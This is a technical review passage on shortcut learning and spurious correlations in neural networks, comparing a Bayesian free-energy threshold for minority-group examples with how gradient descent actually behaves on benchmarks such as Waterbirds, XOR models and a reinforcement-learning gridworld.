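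*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simplified model of training in which examples vary in how strongly they show the core and spurious features. Learning can speed up for one example and slow down for another, even if both belong to the same minority group. The make-up of the minority also matters in practice. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, most methods had noticeably lower worst-group accuracy when the mix of bird species in the Waterbirds minority shifted. A critical number of minority examples measured with one mix of species might therefore not hold for another.

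A network that blends the two cues would also improve gradually, without changing rules at all. Suppose it has learned to recognise birds well enough to be right 92% of the time from the bird alone, and it combines this evidence correctly with the background. As with color and digit shape in Marty and colleagues' task, it goes against the background only when the evidence from the bird outweighs the background's odds, which are $(1-p)/p$ if a share $p$ of the data breaks the shortcut. For evidence whose log-odds in favor of the right label follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $2\mu$, accuracy on the minority is

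$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{\sqrt{2\mu}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Being right 92% of the time from the bird alone corresponds to $\mu = 4$, which gives these accuracies:

| Share that breaks the shortcut | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 92% |

The 65% is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured on Waterbirds, but the 92% is only illustrative. The network's ability to recognise birds is the same in every row, and only how much it relies on the background changes. Relying on the background gives the best average accuracy on data like the training set.

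To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need closely spaced counts, such as 50, 70, 100, 140 and 200, with the accuracy of every run reported separately. Recording which test images each network gets right would also help. If networks switch rules, most of the minority images should change from wrong to right between two neighbouring counts. If difficulty matters instead, they should change a few at a time, in much the same order in every run. The experimenter should also test how well a threshold curve and a power law each predict accuracy at counts left out of the fit, because almost any rising curve will fit four or five points.

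Accuracy alone can also mislead about whether a network has changed rules. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, clean accuracy was 16 points lower at a correlation of 0.95 than at 0.8, but a separate measure of reliance on the shortcut was 0.7 at both. The network may have become worse at recognising objects without relying more on the shortcut.

### Is it the count or the fraction?

The free energy formula predicts that the threshold is mainly a count of minority examples, and that this count changes only slowly with dataset size. In the blending calculation, accuracy depends only on the fraction of minority examples. Doubling every group leaves $p$ the same, so a network that already recognises birds as well as it can wouldn't improve.

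Some theories of training also give a threshold in terms of the fraction. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, analysed the first steps of gradient descent, when a network behaves almost like a linear model. The shortcut's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the difference between the number of examples where it works and the number where it fails, divided by the total. With two balanced classes, the shortcut's contribution grows faster than the core feature's when

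$$(1-2p)\,B^2 > 1$$

where $B$ is the strength of the shortcut feature relative to the core feature. If $B^2 = 2$, the shortcut leads unless at least 25% of the data breaks it, however large the dataset is.

*Let Samples Speak* derives the same inequality differently. It proves that, when the inequality holds, every minority example is closer to the wrong class's average position in a network's features than to its own class's. A classifier that picked the nearest class average would go from 0% to 100% accuracy on the minority as the fraction passed the threshold. This classifier has no complexity penalty, so a sharp rise wouldn't by itself be evidence for the free energy account. Yang and colleagues' result covers only early training, though, and a network may learn the core feature later.

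Zhou and colleagues derive a threshold that depends on the amount of data. In their linear model, a learner's ability to recover the stable features undergoes a transition at a total number of examples proportional to $k(d-k)/\gamma^2$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $k$ is the number of dimensions that the stable features occupy, and $\gamma$ measures how much the incidental features vary between environments. As in the free energy formula, enlarging the dataset without changing its mixture can therefore carry a learner past the threshold. This couldn't happen if the threshold depended only on the minority fraction. However, the result assumes the learner knows which environment each example came from, so it doesn't directly cover standard training.

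The experiments that come closest to separating count from fraction give conflicting results. Adding a few counterexamples can have a large effect. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a CIFAR-10 network had learned to respond to a small patch, and adding the patch to a picture changed its answer 33.5% of the time. After an update with 50 relevant counterexamples, this rate fell to about 10.1%, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. An update with 50 similar images that lacked the patch reduced the rate by less in all five runs, by 14.6 percentage points on average. Both updates added 50 images, so the comparison shows that the type of example matters, but not what would happen if the majority were larger.

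Two results suggest that the number of minority examples matters more than their fraction of the data. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) removed majority examples while retraining a classifier with group DRO, which changed the minority fraction but not the count, and found no significant difference. In Rolf and colleagues' animal and vehicle task, the fitted loss for each of the two groups depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group and hardly at all on the total.

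Under standard training, discarding majority images improves worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found this in their balancing experiments, even though the number of shortcut-breaking images also fell. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) reports the same benefit for models trained on the leading features of Waterbirds images. A threshold based only on the number of shortcut-breaking images can't explain these results.

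The number of shortcut-breaking examples may affect whether a network learns the intended feature, while their fraction may affect how much the network relies on that feature once learned. This would reconcile the results. Group DRO already adjusts the weight of each group, so removing majority images hardly changes the balance between groups. Standard training does not, so removing majority images makes the background a less reliable predictor of the label.

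A small experiment could test this directly:

| | 5,000 images in total | 20,000 images in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 break the shortcut | 2% | 0.5% |
| 400 break the shortcut | 8% | 2% |

If worst-group accuracy depends on the fraction of minority examples, it should be the same for the two datasets with 2%, whereas if it depends on the count, it should be the same for the two datasets in each row. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The free energy formula also predicts almost the same threshold whether minority images are added to the dataset or replace majority images, and this prediction is untested on these benchmarks too.

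Extra minority examples help only if they are labeled correctly. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trained strong models on labels from weaker teacher models and varied the minority's share of the newly labeled data, from 5% to 50% for Waterbirds. A larger minority share increased the strong model's improvement over its teacher when the teacher had learned from balanced groups, but reduced it when the teacher had learned the shortcut. A teacher that relies on the background tends to label a waterbird on land as a landbird, which makes the image evidence for the shortcut.

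### Retraining only the last layer

There is direct evidence that a network can learn a feature and make little use of it. The last layer of an image classifier is a set of weights that turns the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) froze the earlier layers of a trained network and retrained only the last layer. According to *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, retraining on a balanced subset was enough to improve worst-group error. The earlier layers must therefore have contained information about the intended feature that the original last layer didn't fully use.

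*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* gives worst-group accuracies for three ways of retraining the last layer. The first column of results below comes from Zhang and colleagues' standard training, so the comparison is approximate.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Retrained, reweighted groups | Retrained, balanced subset | Retrained, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
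| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 87.1% | 81.1% | 90.2% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 85.0% | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | not reported | 67.0% | 64.0% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 56.4% | 59.3% | 69.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the shortcut's harm seems to come from the last layer. But on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, only group DRO clearly improved on standard training. *Let Samples Speak* also kept the earlier layers frozen. It added a linear adjustment to suppress the spurious features and retrained the classifier, without group labels. It reports an average gain of 20% in worst-group accuracy over standard training.

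Training only the last layer, with the features frozen, poses a problem for the idea of a single complexity gap between the shortcut and the intended solution. The last layer is then an ordinary logistic regression. With a small penalty on large weights, its loss has a single minimum, which moves continuously as the mix of training data changes. The shortcut and the intended solution don't occupy separate regions, so the complexity gap is zero and the crossover formula doesn't apply. Worst-group accuracy should therefore improve smoothly as the minority fraction rises, much as it does in the blending calculation.

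A complexity gap can still exist in the earlier layers, where the network has to learn the intended feature. This gap may hardly arise on Waterbirds, because researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Such a network can probably recognise birds before it sees any waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much information a network's features carry about the label and found that it was high on Waterbirds even under standard training. In their colored digits, it fell as the color shortcut became stronger, so the network was losing the intended feature, and a crossover between features is more plausible there.

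Alloula and colleagues' results also suggest that the earlier layers respond more strongly to the data than the last layer does. On skin images, a group's share of the data affected the loss ten times as much when they fine-tuned the whole network as when they fine-tuned only the last layer, at least for groups defined by where the images came from.

A better test of the predicted threshold would therefore be to train networks on different numbers of shortcut-breaking examples, retrain each network's last layer on the same balanced dataset, and then measure worst-group accuracy. If networks learn the intended feature at a critical count, accuracy after retraining should rise sharply there, even if accuracy before retraining rises slowly. Because the balanced dataset would also contain shortcut-breaking examples, the experiment would need a baseline network whose original training included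 none. If that network also reaches high worst-group accuracy after retraining, it learned the intended feature without shortcut-breaking examples, so there is no critical count for learning it.

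## Why might gradient descent miss the predicted crossover?

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, which doesn't depend on training time. At each dataset size, the posterior weighs all regions of parameter space, however far apart they are. Gradient descent starts from one setting of the parameters and takes small steps that usually lower the loss, so it reaches a better solution only if those steps lead there and training lasts long enough. The result can also depend on the starting point, as Varma and colleagues found with grokking.

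Each step of gradient descent depends on the slope of the loss, not on how much of parameter space a solution occupies. A network could therefore keep a shortcut well past the critical count or drop it too early.

### The transition missing from training

Both errors appear in the toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues. In their posterior samples, the 6-gon replaced the 5-gon at 600 to 700 examples. They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, where the 6-gon should dominate. One set of runs started near a 4-gon and made 4,500 passes through the data, and another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples and made 5,000 passes. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known polygons and dropped suddenly between them. Some runs went from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, and some continued to the 5⁺-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw one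 go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

They suggest that this transition may be possible but very unlikely at any given step, plausibly because of the shape of the loss. Small changes to the 5-gon's sixth arrow and its bias don't affect the loss, so no gradient acts on them. If the bias drifts above zero, the loss starts to fall, but this leads to the 5⁺-gon. To get from there to the 6-gon, the network would have to grow a sixth arrow and move the other five closer together. The 5⁺-gon is a local minimum, so no small change of that kind lowers the loss. Still, most of the 30 random seeds in the first set of runs produced no transition at all, so few of those runs had a chance to make this one.

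With 1,000 examples, gradient descent moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon earlier than the formula predicts, because the 5⁺-gon had lower loss. Moving to the 5⁺-gon raises λ by 1.5 and lowers the loss by only 0.00694, so the predicted crossover is at about 1,590 examples. At 1,000 examples, the 5-gon's posterior probability should be about 30 times the 5⁺-gon's, a difference of about 3.4 nats in log probability.

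### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", a transition of the posterior between the same two solutions at some dataset size. The converse of this Bayesian antecedent hypothesis does not hold, because the posterior can move its mass between distant regions even if a high barrier separates them. It can therefore make transitions that training never makes, such as the one from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

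Conversely, a transition in training lowers the loss, and a solution with lower loss always has the higher posterior probability once there is enough data. This is a crossover only if the old solution had the higher posterior probability on less data, which usually means it was simpler. If we ignore the constant terms, the hypothesis is therefore that λ rises whenever training drops to a lower plateau.

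Chen and colleagues checked this for eight transitions they had seen in training. The estimated λ rose in all eight. When they added constants for the prior and plotted the free energies, six of the transitions appeared to have antecedents. The other two were inconclusive because their crossovers would come at very small dataset sizes, where a slight error in λ or a constant can remove them.

If training follows the same sequence of solutions as the posterior does as data grows, each transition must also lower the loss by less per unit of added complexity (λ) than the one before. The last two transitions in the longest sequence meet this condition. The move to the 5-gon lowered the loss by 0.018 per unit of λ, and the move to the 5⁺-gon lowered it by 0.005.

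The hypothesis implies that when a network abandons a shortcut during training, the posterior would also shift away from it at some dataset size. But that size may differ from the training set's, as the 5⁺-gon shows, and a crossover in the posterior doesn't guarantee one in training. So the hypothesis doesn't let us predict a trained network's behavior from a critical count.

### A shortcut that holds back XOR

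*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves its theorem for inputs that are lists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers agree, a rule known as XOR. The third number matches the label except on a fraction $p$ of the examples, and the rest are random. The shortcut therefore uses only the third number, while the intended solution must compare the first two. The network has one hidden layer, and every training step uses a fresh batch, so memorising examples does not help.

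If the third number is random too, such a network can learn XOR from about $d$ examples times a power of $\log d$. By the theorem, when the shortcut is present and the network sees about that much data, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority as $d$ grows. This result requires a small learning rate, small initial weights and batches of many more than $d(\log d)^6/\theta^2$ examples, where $\theta$ is the size of the initial weights. When the initial weights are very small, the batches are so large that the network sees far more data than it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, but it still follows the shortcut.

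The theorem also requires the minority fraction $p$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so $p$ shrinks to zero as $d$ grows. It therefore doesn't cover a series of datasets in which $p$ stays at 5%. The number of shortcut-breaking examples can still grow, because the dataset grows faster than $d(\log d)^6$. If $p$ is $1/(\log d)^2$, for example, that number grows faster than $d$.

Four hidden units are enough to compute XOR, and each has about $d$ weights, so in a network with fewer than $d$ hidden units the complexity gap is at most a small multiple of $d$. The free energy formula then gives a rough upper limit on the critical count, a small multiple of $d \ln n$. A dataset that satisfies the theorem can contain many more shortcut-breaking examples than that, and gradient descent still doesn't abandon the shortcut.

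The paper's illustrative training run, with 100 inputs, ten hidden units, batches of 5,000 and a minority share of 10%, shows the same thing. By the parameter count, the complexity gap is at most about 205, so with a calibrated shortcut the crossover should come by about 5,400 examples, little more than one batch. But the shortcut dominated for many batches. The formula assumes that $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, and this calculation leaves out the constants, but the constants would have to be very large to explain the difference.

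The proof suggests a better explanation. The shortcut and the XOR feature both grow exponentially from small random weights, at first at similar rates. But unlike either of the first two numbers, the third predicts the label by itself, which gives the shortcut a head start by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. Once the network is confident on the majority examples, they contribute almost no gradient, and the XOR feature nearly stops growing.

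### What changes with a fixed minority share

If the minority share $p$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the shortcut's confidence stops rising at about $1-p$, where it is calibrated. The minority examples still have a high loss at that confidence, so the XOR feature can keep growing. In simulations with a large enough minority share, several hidden units learned XOR around step 500.

The paper has no full proof for this case, but it analyses an idealised network with one hidden unit. After the shortcut has settled at its calibrated level, the XOR feature grows exponentially at the rate

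$$R(p) = 2p(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table gives the time until the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut, using the learning rate of 0.05 and batch size of 5,000 from the simulations. The XOR feature starts at 0.001, roughly its initial size in the simulations.

| Minority share | Training steps | Minority examples seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 185,000 |
| 1% | 1,690 | 84,000 |
| 0.1% | 11,400 | 57,000 |
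| 0.01% | 87,100 | 44,000 |

When the minority share falls by a factor of 1,000, the number of minority examples seen before the crossing falls by a factor of only about four. The critical count for a calibrated shortcut behaves similarly, because for small $p$ the shortcut's loss per example and the rate $R(p)$ both depend mainly on $p\ln(1/p)$. However, the numbers in the last column also depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the initial weights, none of which appear in the free energy formula. For example, doubling the batch size doubles every number in that column without changing the number of steps.

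A developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps could therefore see a threshold that has little to do with complexity. If training lasts 5,000 steps, this idealised network drops the shortcut at a minority share of 1% but not at 0.1%. With 15,000 steps, it drops the shortcut at both shares.

### How much a learned shortcut slows learning

*Complexity Matters* gives a simple formula for the slowdown. The gradient from an example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. A calibrated shortcut gives the wrong label a probability of $p$ on the majority and $1-p$ on the minority, so the average over the data is

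$$(1-p)\,p + p\,(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$$

An untrained network gives the wrong label a probability of one half. The gradient towards the core feature is therefore $4p(1-p)$ times what it would be without the shortcut, where $p$ is the minority share. This factor is 36% when the minority share is 10%, 4% when it is 1% and 0.4% when it is 0.1%. Half of this gradient comes from the minority examples, even when they are only 1% of the data.

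The experiments measured how long small networks took to learn a core feature from a constant supply of new data. In one version, the core feature and the shortcut were both parities, which are products of some of the ±1 inputs. A parity of more inputs takes longer to learn. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The free energy formula predicts the first result but has trouble explaining the second, because it implies that a network should switch from the shortcut to a core feature of similar complexity after very little data.

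Training time hardly changed with the strength of the correlation up to a certain level, then rose abruptly. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the shortcut held for 99% of the examples, so the shortcut only delayed learning. On datasets of limited size, slower learning went with poorer final performance.

Parities also show that a rule can be short to describe and still hard for gradient descent to find. Suppose the shortcut is the product of 4 inputs out of 50 and the intended solution is the product of 10. Specifying the 4 inputs takes about 18 bits and specifying the 10 takes about 33, so the complexity gap is about 15 bits. If 10% of the examples break the shortcut, an ideal compressor should switch to the intended solution after about 33 examples, about three of which break the shortcut. Gradient descent needs far more examples,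 because the time to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the product.

The difference grows with the size of the input. Going from 50 inputs to 100 adds only about 7 bits to the gap, but by the paper's formula for the start of training, it multiplies the ratio of the shortcut gradient to the core-feature gradient by about eight. Marty and colleagues' method should partly avoid this problem, because the learning curves it uses already reflect how hard a rule is to find.

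### Reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The crossover condition keeps the same form, with the regret gap in place of the loss gap and episodes in place of training examples.

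The theorem covers optimal policies under a condition that holds, for example, when actions have predictable results. For other policies, it requires a further condition that has to be checked case by case. A shortcut is never optimal when some episodes break it, so this further condition matters for any prediction about shortcuts.

The experiments tested the theory on an agent that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Going to the top-left corner is therefore a shortcut, but it fails in nearly all episodes of the second kind. These made up 60% of episodes in the main experiments, so the shortcut failed more often than it worked.

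For long periods of training, the agent followed policies that favoured the corner. At first it moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 trained networks, regret fell with each change of policy, while the estimated learning coefficient rose, averaging 28, 126 and 329 for the three policies.

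These results support the predicted direction of change. Elliott and colleagues also derive the critical number of episodes, but their main experiments don't compare the predicted number with an observed one. They varied the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese from 40% to 70%, along with how much the agent discounted later rewards. The route depended on both settings, and in some combinations the agent skipped the second policy. Even the lowest share was far above that of a typical minority group, which is 5% or less.

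A numerical prediction would also have been imprecise. The gap in the coefficient λ between the second and third policies averages about 203, but λ varied so much between networks that a gap calculated from two of them could easily be anywhere from 105 to 300. It also fell gradually after the agent had learned the third policy, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. So the predicted number of episodes would depend on which networks the experimenter used and when in training they measured λ.

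### Is complexity the right thing to measure?

Other problems concern the complexity term itself. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets of 3,200 training examples with two features and made one feature more available by multiplying it by a constant. When each feature predicted the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they sometimes preferred it even when it was the worse predictor.

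In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times larger than the core feature, which was right 90% of the time. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. If each rule used only the sign of its feature and was calibrated, the core rule's total loss would be about 312 nats lower. The complexity gap should be close to zero, because each rule reads one direction in the input. A comparison of loss and λ would therefore favor the core feature by a wide margin.

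The effect also appeared in images. A ResNet-18 classified pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colors both helped predict the label. It relied too much on whichever shape covered more of the picture, even when that shape's color predicted the label less reliably. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than a bird does. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single layer of nonlinear hidden units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

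The free energy formula can account for part of this. A faint feature needs larger weights to have the same effect on the output, so a prior that favours small weights penalises it. This penalty changes the constant term but not λ, so availability should affect a Bayesian learner less as the dataset grows. Hermann and colleagues used one training set size in these experiments, and repeating them with ten or a hundred times as much data would test this. Prequential coding might capture availability better than λ does, because a network should need fewer examples to learn a more available feature, and that feature's measured complexity would then be lower.

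A second objection is that λ describes a limit that real datasets never reach. One critic argues that for many networks, the shape of the loss that determines λ can be detected only with astronomically large datasets, and that the effective complexity at realistic sizes is much lower. The critic's example is a small network with smooth hidden units that must learn to output zero. Its output is a sum of many components, most of them too faint to detect with a dataset of ordinary size. Weights that affect only those components can vary freely, so they add almost nothing to the effective complexity.

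Other researchers replied that the critic had overstated the limiting value of λ for this network, and the critic agreed. The researchers also noted that λ can be small in a linear network of any width, so the argument doesn't apply to every network. The critic still maintains that the limit is out of reach for networks with smooth, nonlinear units, but accepts that sampling estimates of complexity are meaningful at the dataset size used to make them.

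If the critic is right, the penalty isn't simply $\Delta\lambda \ln n$, because the complexity gap itself changes with $n$. We would have to add up the gap over all dataset sizes so far:

$$\text{penalty} = \int_0^{\ln n} \Delta\lambda(u)\,du, \qquad u = \ln(\text{dataset size})$$

In the critic's sampling experiment, the estimated complexity grew roughly with the square of $\ln n$. Suppose a complexity gap grows in the same way and reaches 50 at 10,000 examples. The usual formula gives a penalty of 461 nats, but the integral gives a third of that, 154 nats. With both rules 90% confident, the critical count falls from 210 to 70. The experiment used a single toy network, so the growth rate may differ in other networks. An experimenter could check whether the gap grows by estimating it at several dataset sizes before using it to predict a count.
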